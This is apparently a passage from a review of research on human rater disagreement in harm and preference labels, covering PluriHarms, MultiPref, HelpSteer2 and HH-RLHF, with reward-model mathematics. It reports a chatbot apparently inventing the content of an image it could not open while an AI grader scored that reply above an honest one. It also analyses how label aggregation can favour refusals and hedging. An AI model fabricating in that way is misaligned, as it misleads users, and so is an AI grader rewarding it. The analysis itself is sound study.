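In the second dataset, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States scored the same 150 requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to give a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children across borders marked the top. To find borderline cases, the researchers had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from innocent to plainly harmful, and selected the 150 mostly from the middle of that range. As with DICES, the amount of disagreement therefore doesn't show how much raters would disagree about ordinary requests.

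Each person scored each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to compare each person's scores for different requests with similar meanings. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and found seven pairs, which gave 673 comparisons across the raters. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 comparisons (36%).

But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers themselves thought one request was worse than the other. On average, raters scored a question about the personal details of pupils at a particular school about 23 points higher than one about how the school records and shares grades. This distinction is reasonable, but it still adds to the 240.

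The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are better evidence. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of comparisons for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

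One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and those decisions are open to dispute. One of the software requests includes "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", so a rater who scored the second higher may just have read closely. In the reactor pair, "ignoring alarms" sounds dangerous to anyone, while "maximize reactor power output" could pass for routine engineering. Someone who missed the danger in the second version misunderstood the request more than they constructed a preference.

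The reason may not matter much for a model trained on such labels, because either way, requests that the policy treats alike carry contradictory labels. A hundred raters give a fairly precise figure for how often this happens with these three pairs, but three pairs are a poor sample of all the ways to reword a dangerous request.

### A lean in one direction

Random mistakes do less damage when there are many raters, because scores that are too high largely cancel scores that are too low. The average of a hundred independent scores has a tenth of the random error of a single score. But if the scores tend to err in the same direction, those errors don't cancel, and adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

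Ghafouri and colleagues report a lean of this kind in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected among as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored requests on the same theme more alike than requests in general, and a ratio near 1 means that scores were no more alike within a theme. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. If the stricter half is right, the average of the whole pool is about 6.6 points too low, and adding more raters would not correct it.

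To see whether this would change any labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as "harmful". They report that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, however, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. These add up to 28 of the 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine two separate comparisons. In that case, filtering out the inconsistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts on borderline requests would flip with any half of the raters, and the paper gives no figure for halves chosen at random.

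More fundamentally, the ratio doesn't test whether a rater would give the same score twice. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, such as a question about the legal steps for buying a gun and a request for help smuggling guns. A rater who scores these 5 and 95 will tend to have a high ratio, and a rater who scores both 90 will tend to have a low one, though the first rater is arguably more careful. So the correlation may mean only that strict raters judge by topic and lenient raters by the details of the request. If so, removing the "inconsistent" raters for quality control would impose the stricter standard on everyone.

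The effect of a rater's leniency also depends on the type of label. A rater who is 13 points more lenient about everything may label some responses safe that they would otherwise have labeled unsafe, because those labels depend on a cut-off. The same rater would still rank any two responses in the same order. Leniency would distort comparisons only if it were greater for some kinds of response than for others.

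### Carelessness and better noise models

Inconsistent raters may simply not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. The PluriHarms raters also handled clear cases well. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing a check, and the rest gave average scores of 92 to three plainly harmful requests and 7 to three plainly benign ones. But a person can pass three checks and still skim many of the 150 requests. A skimmer would recognise a question about an executive's degree as harmless but could easily misunderstand a request about a reactor, so the variation between pairs doesn't rule out carelessness.

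A more technical objection is that statisticians already know how to handle noisy raters. They can add parameters to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater's reliability, or treat wavering as a weak preference. If someone prefers response A to response B three times out of four, the formula gives a score gap of about 1.1, which is a usable training signal. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they reply that the four categories need different treatment and that a single noise model with extra parameters would not distinguish them. They add that standard noise models work badly when errors lean one way.

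The second part of the reply is weaker than the first, because a separate offset for each rater would account for a constant 13-point lean, although the developer still wouldn't know whose level was right. The first part is stronger because no statistical model can reliably distinguish a firm minority view from a passing whim with only one rating per item.

It is unknown whether any of this changes a finished chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they call the benefit of filtering an open question.

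### Fitting a model to each rater

Modeling each rater separately makes sense for the first pool of a hundred people imagined above, where every rater has a firm view, but is pointless for the second, where raters differ only by chance.

PluriHarms provides evidence that real raters are at least partly like the first pool. Li and colleagues gave language models the scores for 100 requests and had them predict each person's scores for the other 50. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points when it was given the person's own scores, compared with 25.6 when it was given the group's average scores and 38.6 for random guesses. If a person's scores were mostly noise, they could hardly improve predictions of that person's other scores. But part of the gain may come from how people use the scale, since a model can quickly learn that someone gives high scores to everything.

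*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) supports the same conclusion with a different labelling task. It asked people how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it, and let them choose more than one answer. They chose a single answer 83% of the time, and much of the variation was between people rather than within one person's answers. This is only indirect evidence, because a person who is sure of one answer can be equally sure of the opposite a few days later.

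The remaining error of 19.5 points could reflect views that GPT-5 failed to learn or inconsistency in raters' answers that no model could predict. The same doubt applies to jury learning and to the rules that Oesterling and colleagues inferred for individual DICES raters. If a rater dissented on a whim, a model of that rater may reproduce the dissent as though it were a point of view.

Developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting steadier people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. A developer on a tighter budget could repeat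 the items on which a rater had dissented, plus enough others to disguise the test. If the rater gave the same answer again, the developer could keep the dissent as a minority view.

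## What reward models learn from split votes

Recording raters' minority views affects the chatbot only if the reward model can learn from them. In principle it can, because under the usual training formula a 3-to-2 vote between two responses should lead to a small gap between their scores. In experiments, reward models trained on every vote produced smaller score gaps overall, but the gaps were about as large for divisive pairs as for uncontroversial ones.

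Most of the evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). With help from the creators of two existing datasets, the researchers released the raters' individual votes, which had been public only as merged labels. They collected no new labels.

### How often raters split, and over what

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair and either called a tie or said which response was better, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a person's two scores as a vote, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They also restored the items with the most disagreement, which the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

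A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. One strong vote against one slight one was enough, so these figures include some fairly mild disputes. In the test sets, 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs had significant preferences in both directions.

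The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allowed more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
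| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
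| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

The paper's abstract calls the last class "annotation errors", but the mistakes are in the responses. Raters miss them or disagree about how much they matter.

Refusals played a part in at least a fifth of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in very few of HelpSteer2's. This is probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to train models to be harmless.

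In one pair of responses, the user had asked what concepts the model would put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal, and the other described the question as fascinating and answered it. Raters who split over this pair disagree about whether the model should answer at all.

Pairs in which both responses declined were four times as common in MultiPref. One prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. The first response was that Latinos, like everyone, have the capacity for both privilege and oppression, and the second apologised and corrected the assumption. Neither accepts the premise, so the raters were choosing between ways of turning the question down. Contradictory labels on such pairs might make a chatbot's tone erratic, or make it alternate between soft and blunt refusals where the policy requires one of them. They wouldn't make it answer one version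 of a question and refuse another. Much of the disagreement over refusals in MultiPref is therefore weak evidence about contradictory rulings on whether to answer. (The 5% may be too low, however. The researchers' example for the safety row is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response lists some and the other objects.)

Raters agree much more when they judge harm alone than when they judge overall preference. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found that raters preferred opposite responses overall in 46% of MultiPref pairs, but that their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent in 87%. Most pairs probably contain two harmless responses, which makes agreement easy. The figures are also consistent with raters agreeing on which response is riskier but disagreeing on how much risk to accept for a useful answer.

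Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in individual taste and outlook, and that developers are therefore wrong to treat them as noise. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from reading the responses and didn't ask the raters. The researchers' classifications also matched only moderately well, with a kappa just under 0.6.

The data also can't rule out wavering. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two:

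$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The first term is the chance that two different people give opposite votes on a pair, and the second is the chance that one person gives opposite votes on two occasions. $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement. In both of the imagined pools in the previous section, two different people conflict 48% of the time. The difference is 0.48 for the firm raters, who never contradict themselves, and zero for the wavering raters, who contradict themselves also 48% of the time. The votes on each MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pair come from different people, so they supply only the first term.

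There is some evidence that the votes are more than noise. HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, also records how strongly each rater preferred a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences among raters who favoured the same response predicted a held-out rater's vote. Across about 57,000 held-out votes, the correlation was about 0.30. This modestly supports the decision to set aside pairs with only slight preferences.

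### A vote of 3 to 2 in the training formula

Suppose three raters choose response A and two choose response B, and let $g$ be the score gap $r_A - r_B$. A developer who keeps all five votes as separate training examples minimises the average penalty

$$L(g) = -\tfrac{3}{5}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{2}{5}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater chooses A. The slope of this curve is $\sigma(g) - \tfrac{3}{5}$. It is negative while the predicted probability is below 60% and positive above that, so the penalty is lowest when the model predicts exactly 60%. That happens at

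$$g = \ln\frac{3}{2} \approx 0.41$$

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the second term disappears and the penalty is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Its slope is $\sigma(g) - 1$, which is negative for every gap, so moving the scores further apart always reduces the penalty. A vote of 5 to 0 produces the same formula with or without merging.

| Score gap | Penalty for 3 to 2, every vote kept | Penalty for 3 to 2 merged, or for 5 to 0 |
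|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.713 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1.249 | 0.049 |

When every vote is kept, the penalty for a 4 to 1 vote is lowest at a score gap of ln 4, or 1.39. With four raters, as in MultiPref, the best gap is ln 3, or 1.10, for a 3 to 1 vote and zero for a 2 to 2 vote.

In practice, the gap doesn't grow without limit, because training stops after a few passes through the data and the model uses the same parameters to score every pair. Conflicting labels on similar pairs also limit the gap, but they don't fully correct it when the labels are majority votes. Suppose 60% of all raters prefer A, and the dataset contains many equivalent pairs, which the reward model scores alike. If the developer keeps every vote, the gap that best fits the labels is 0.41. With majority labels from panels of three, about 65% of the labels favour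 A, and the best-fitting gap rises to 0.61. It is 0.77 with panels of five and 1.01 with panels of nine.

When 60% of raters prefer response A, a developer who pays for more raters and merges their votes gets more consistent labels but a more exaggerated preference for A. InstructGPT's method of using one rater for most comparisons avoids this, since a randomly chosen rater favours A 60% of the time.

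### Score gaps on new pairs

The derivation gives the best gap for pairs in the training data. A reward model in use scores responses that nobody has voted on, and it can give a contested pair a small gap only if something in the text indicates that people would disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained one model on majority labels and another on every vote. They then took about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, recorded the probability that the reward model assigned to the response it scored higher, and averaged the results. This probability can't fall below 50%, and a higher figure means a larger gap between the two scores.

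| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

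On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels favoured one response slightly more strongly in diverging pairs than in agreed ones, equivalent to reward gaps of roughly 1.4 and 1.3. Training on every vote reduced both gaps to about 0.7 but left them almost equal. On HelpSteer2, models trained by either method favoured one response slightly less strongly in diverging pairs than in agreed ones, by three or four percentage points. The lower figures for ties show that the models had learned to recognise pairs whose responses were about equally good, but they had not learned to recognise pairs in which people would strongly favour opposite sides.

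Training on every vote did make the models' probabilities roughly right on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its favoured response with how often that response matched individual raters' votes. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured responses an average probability of 76%, but they matched only 66% of the time. For the model trained on every vote, both figures were about 65%. On HelpSteer2, training on every vote reduced the gap from about four percentage points to one. The probabilities were not right for each kind of pair, however. On pairs where no rater had opposed the majority, the MultiPref model trained on every vote gave its favoured response only about 67%, whereas a model that could identify such pairs would have given a figure much closer to 100%.

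A newer paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), also found that Bradley-Terry reward models trained on the share of votes for each response gave smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels. The training data came from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset of AI-generated preferences.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, training on MultiPref's majority labels gave higher accuracy than training on its vote shares (75.9% against 71.7%), but it gave lower accuracy on a test drawn from human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). On the second test, the predicted probabilities had an average squared error of 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with vote shares. Answering "50%" every time would have given 0.25, so majority labels did worse than that and vote shares only slightly better.

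### Predicting a spread of scores

When a Bradley-Terry reward model gives two responses similar scores, raters may see little difference between them or may be sharply divided over which is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response.

Their main version gives each response an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, as though each rater drew a personal score from a bell curve. A rater's vote depends on the difference between the two scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The difference has standard deviation

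$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that a rater will usually score similar responses alike. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted mix of votes is as close as possible to the real one.

Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, only 20% will call a tie, and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a score gap of zero.

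The researchers measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
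| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, trained only on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, trained on the full mix of votes | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

Two much larger reward models that use ordinary scores, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), got 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone doesn't help.

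The distributional models that learned from the full mix of votes picked the preferred response about as often as the Bradley-Terry models did, so a developer would lose little by using them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to find divisive pairs, which developers could then remove or handle separately. This would cost less than collecting several votes on every pair. But with an AUROC of only 0.65, the models would miss many divisive pairs and flag many uncontroversial ones. A sensible use might be to decide which pairs to send to more raters.

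The version trained only on which response won also chose the preferred response much less often, 53.3% of the time on MultiPref. Fang and colleagues prove that such data can't determine the spread of the scores. Multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves the predicted votes unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer A, for example, the difference between the average scores may be 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The fixed cut-offs for slight and significant preferences set the scale in Zhang and colleagues' model.

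Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two rough labels for each response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low bar and the other whether it exceeds a high bar. This raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. But the labels came from another reward model or from AI raters, so some of the gain may reflect those models' judgement.

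A single bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a divided group of raters whose scores cluster around two values. Wang and colleagues instead use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for a given response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

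They compared the results with the individual ratings released by Zhang and colleagues. Separate clusters appeared in 37.6% of the model's outputs where people's helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% where they differed by at least two points, and 63.2% where they included both low and high scores. The trend is in the right direction, but clusters also appeared for more than a third of the responses on which people nearly agreed. Used as a yes-or-no detector of disagreement, the presence of clusters would have an AUROC of about 0.59 for ratings at least two points apart and 0.63 for those with both low and high scores. These figures are no better than the results from 2024, though the comparison is rough because they concern single responses rather than pairs.

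The spread was still useful for deciding when not to trust the model. When Wang and colleagues excluded the 30% of comparisons with the most overlap between the two sets of scores, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness and from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness.

Another approach is to train several ordinary reward models and count how many give each response the higher score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines eight weak models in this way and predicts vote shares more accurately than any single model could by always picking the majority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer A, a model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, on that pair. This limit applies to models that output only a winner, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can express 60% through its score gap if it has learned that the pair is contested.

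### AI raters on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how an AI rater handles diverging pairs. They used the standard prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, which allows ties. On MultiPref, the rater named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%), but in only 42.6% of pairs that most people had called ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

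The researchers think an AI rater should declare a tie when people disagree over which of two responses is better. Otherwise, they argue, evaluations penalise a chatbot that follows a consistent policy on contested requests, such as refusing whenever anyone thinks it should. This is debatable, because if the developer's policy settles the case, the AI rater ought to favour the response that follows it, however people voted. But a general-purpose prompt doesn't contain the developer's policy, so the AI rater's choice reflects its own leanings.

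Those leanings mostly went against refusals. In 68% of MultiPref's diverging pairs with prompts from the Anthropic collection, the AI rater chose the response that complied, and in 18% it chose the refusal. When both responses refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, and refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65%. Refusals that plainly stated the model could not comply won only 22%.

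Requests for clarification also scored lower. Zhang and colleagues had an AI rater score responses to deliberately vague prompts out of ten. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle a vague prompt, so a chatbot trained to ask would lose marks for a design choice.

To see whether this affects a real benchmark, the researchers applied their distributional model to WildBench, which uses an AI rater to grade answers to real users' prompts. They read the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the AI rater preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A chatbot asked for clarification in six of these, and the AI rater preferred another response in five of the six.

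These are small numbers from the most extreme 5% of the benchmark, and some of the cases aren't really about values. In one, the user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. GPT-4-Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral. The AI rater gave this reply 3 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and evaluated an integral, and the rater gave it 8. If Claude couldn't open the link either, it made up the integral, and the rater scored the honest reply lower.

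A later model was just as ready to choose. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs and let it answer A, B or tie, and it almost always named a winner. When it scored responses separately from 0 to 100, 67% of pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. So the number of ties depends heavily on how one asks, and a tie from an AI rater is a poor sign that people would disagree. (This concerns pairs in general, not ones that had divided human raters.)

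AI raters also disagree with each other. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI raters compare 50,013 pairs of responses. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the raters that chose a winner disagreed with the majority. A developer who uses only one AI rater gets a definite label on these pairs, with no sign that another rater might have picked the other response.

Cao and colleagues also had each AI rater compare the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and harmfulness. When two AI raters chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time about which response had more of a given quality. Agreement was 91.5% for harmfulness but only 64.2% for factual accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight each AI rater gave each quality and found that the weights were stable for each rater but differed between raters. Seven people showed a similar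 pattern on 21 selected cases, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on the qualities.

This fits the contrast in MultiPref between judgements of harm and overall preference. Two raters may agree that an answer is riskier than a refusal and still choose differently, because one gives more weight to usefulness. But the comparison among the AI raters counts only clear judgements that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. This removes many doubtful cases and probably raises the agreement.

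A developer can train an AI rater to estimate how people would vote instead of picking a winner. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with rewards based on how close the estimate is to the votes, one of which uses the squared error. If 60% of people prefer A, an estimate of 100% has an average squared error of 0.40, and an estimate of 60% has the lowest possible, 0.24. It proves that a model that earned the maximum reward would report the true share for almost every pair. But the Bradley-Terry penalty has the same property when a developer keeps every vote, and the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained that way still gave similar score gaps to contested and agreed pairs.

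## One reward model trained on conflicting standards

Two people with identical views can produce opposite labels if a developer gives them different instructions. Suppose one rater is asked which answer to the painkiller question is more helpful, and another is asked which is more harmful. Both might pick the answer that gives the packet limit. If the developer pools their labels, the reward model is trained on one label for that answer and one against it, with no indication that the raters were answering different questions.

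Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the instruction, the rater's identity, the day of the week or a passing lapse of judgement. It therefore includes misread tasks, ambiguous policies, different values and raters' own inconsistency. Because the same mathematics applies to all of these, finding hidden context in a dataset doesn't tell a developer what caused it.

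### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Their main case is HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a dataset from Anthropic that developers have used to train more than 200 models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, the crowdworkers asked for advice or help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counted as preferred. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

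The two standards conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. But Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on both could favour useful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and that larger models were better at this.

A likely explanation is that the reward model could infer which standard applied from the prompt, since most prompts in the helpfulness task were innocent and most in the harmlessness task were attempts to get a bad answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues had this problem when they trained on the original labels. To hide the context, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so their results come from a dataset in which they had deliberately strengthened the conflict. GPT-3.5 agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time when applying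 the same standard, so the relabelling probably also added some disagreement within each standard.

The original dataset may still hide the standard in borderline cases. A question about painkillers could have come from either task.

Standards also varied within the harmlessness task, because Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that some crowdworkers had tried to provoke harm by asking about violent crimes, and others by asking what the model would write in alphabet soup. The researchers also read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged that only 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. They found that 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question, and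 43.7% were harmful but had been preferred only because the alternative was worse.

A harmful response could get a favourable label if it appeared next to a worse one. The reward model has to turn these relative judgements into a single score for each response, and that score also depends on the alternatives the response was compared with.

### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives:

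$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The sum includes a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as a half.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up. It also assumes that training can give each response any score, independently of the others.

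The argument starts from the penalty curve in the previous section. For a single pair, the slope of the penalty is the predicted probability minus the actual share of votes. A response appears in several pairs, so its score affects several slopes at once, and training settles where they add up to zero:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The predictions for individual pairs may be wrong, but each response's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins. If we add half a win to both totals for a comparison of the response with itself, every response is compared against the same list. A higher score against the same list always means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

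Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rate players in tournaments. The link to hidden context is newer. A developer who pools labels from different people or instructions in effect holds an election under Borda's rule, usually without having chosen that rule.

### An extra alternative that changes the winner

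Suppose a chatbot can answer the painkiller question in full, answer it cautiously or refuse. Fifty-five percent of raters rank the full answer first, the cautious answer second and the refusal last. The other 45% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others.

| Response | Against full | Against cautious | Against refusal | Borda count |
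|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Cautious answer | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The reward model gives the cautious answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the full one. The best-fitting scores put the cautious answer about 0.53 above the full answer, so the model predicts that 63% of raters prefer the cautious answer, when only 45% do. This overestimate balances an underestimate, since the model also predicts that 82% prefer the cautious answer to the refusal, when all of them do.

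If the developer had never sampled a refusal, the full answer would win by 0.525 to 0.475, even though no rater had changed their mind. The refusal cannot win, but it takes votes from the full answer and none from the cautious one, so including it puts the cautious answer first.

Refusals needn't appear often to affect which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some responses are more common than others. If full and cautious answers are equally common, the cautious answer wins once refusals make up more than 10% of the sampled responses. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because several rewordings of one refusal count as several opponents. More generally, Borda's rule favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones backed by a narrow majority. Its critics complain that it rewards blandness, and this may be one reason chatbots hedge.

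Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a nearly fixed ruling. In an idealised version of the process, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward score and $\beta$ grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for departing from the starting model. If $\beta = 10$ and the starting model is equally likely to answer in full or cautiously, the trained model chooses the cautious answer over the full one 99.5% of the time when the comparisons included refusals, but chooses the full answer 88% of the time when they didn't. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that with no penalty, the model always gives the response with the highest Borda count.

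This could produce contradictory rulings on two wordings of the same question if every response had its own score, as the theorem allows, and the developer happened to sample refusals for only one wording. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it would probably score the two wordings similarly and give an arbitrary but consistent ruling. Contradictions between successive models seem more likely, because a new model that rarely refuses would supply few refusals for the next round of comparisons. The next reward model could then favour the full answer even if the policy and raters stayed the same. This is a prediction from the theorem, and researchers have not observed it.

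Majority voting can remove the problem in this example. If every label reflected the majority of all raters, the full answer would win both of its comparisons whether or not the developer included refusals. (Ranking options by how many head-to-head contests they win is called the Copeland rule.) The rulings would be more consistent, but they would go against the preference of the 45% who like the full answer least. The panels developers use are also far too small for this to work. With a separate panel of three for each comparison, the full answer beats the cautious one about 57% of the time, and the cautious answer still has the highest Borda count. The full answer comes first only with panels of 19 or more.

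### Strong and weak preferences

Borda's rule also doesn't account for how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the company trains on its users' choices, the chatbot will mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

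No training method can solve this from comparisons alone. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, and half of the raters value an answer at 3 and the other half at −1. The answer is worth 1 on average, which is more than the refusal. If the values are 1 and −3 instead, the average is −1, which is less than the refusal. Either way, half of the raters prefer the answer, so the labels are the same. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strong each preference was, but used the ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

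Bradley-Terry training still ranks responses by their average value when hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every response. Ordinary lapses of attention might come close to meeting this condition. Disagreement about safety probably doesn't, because raters' views of a full answer to a risky question vary much more than their views of a cautious answer.

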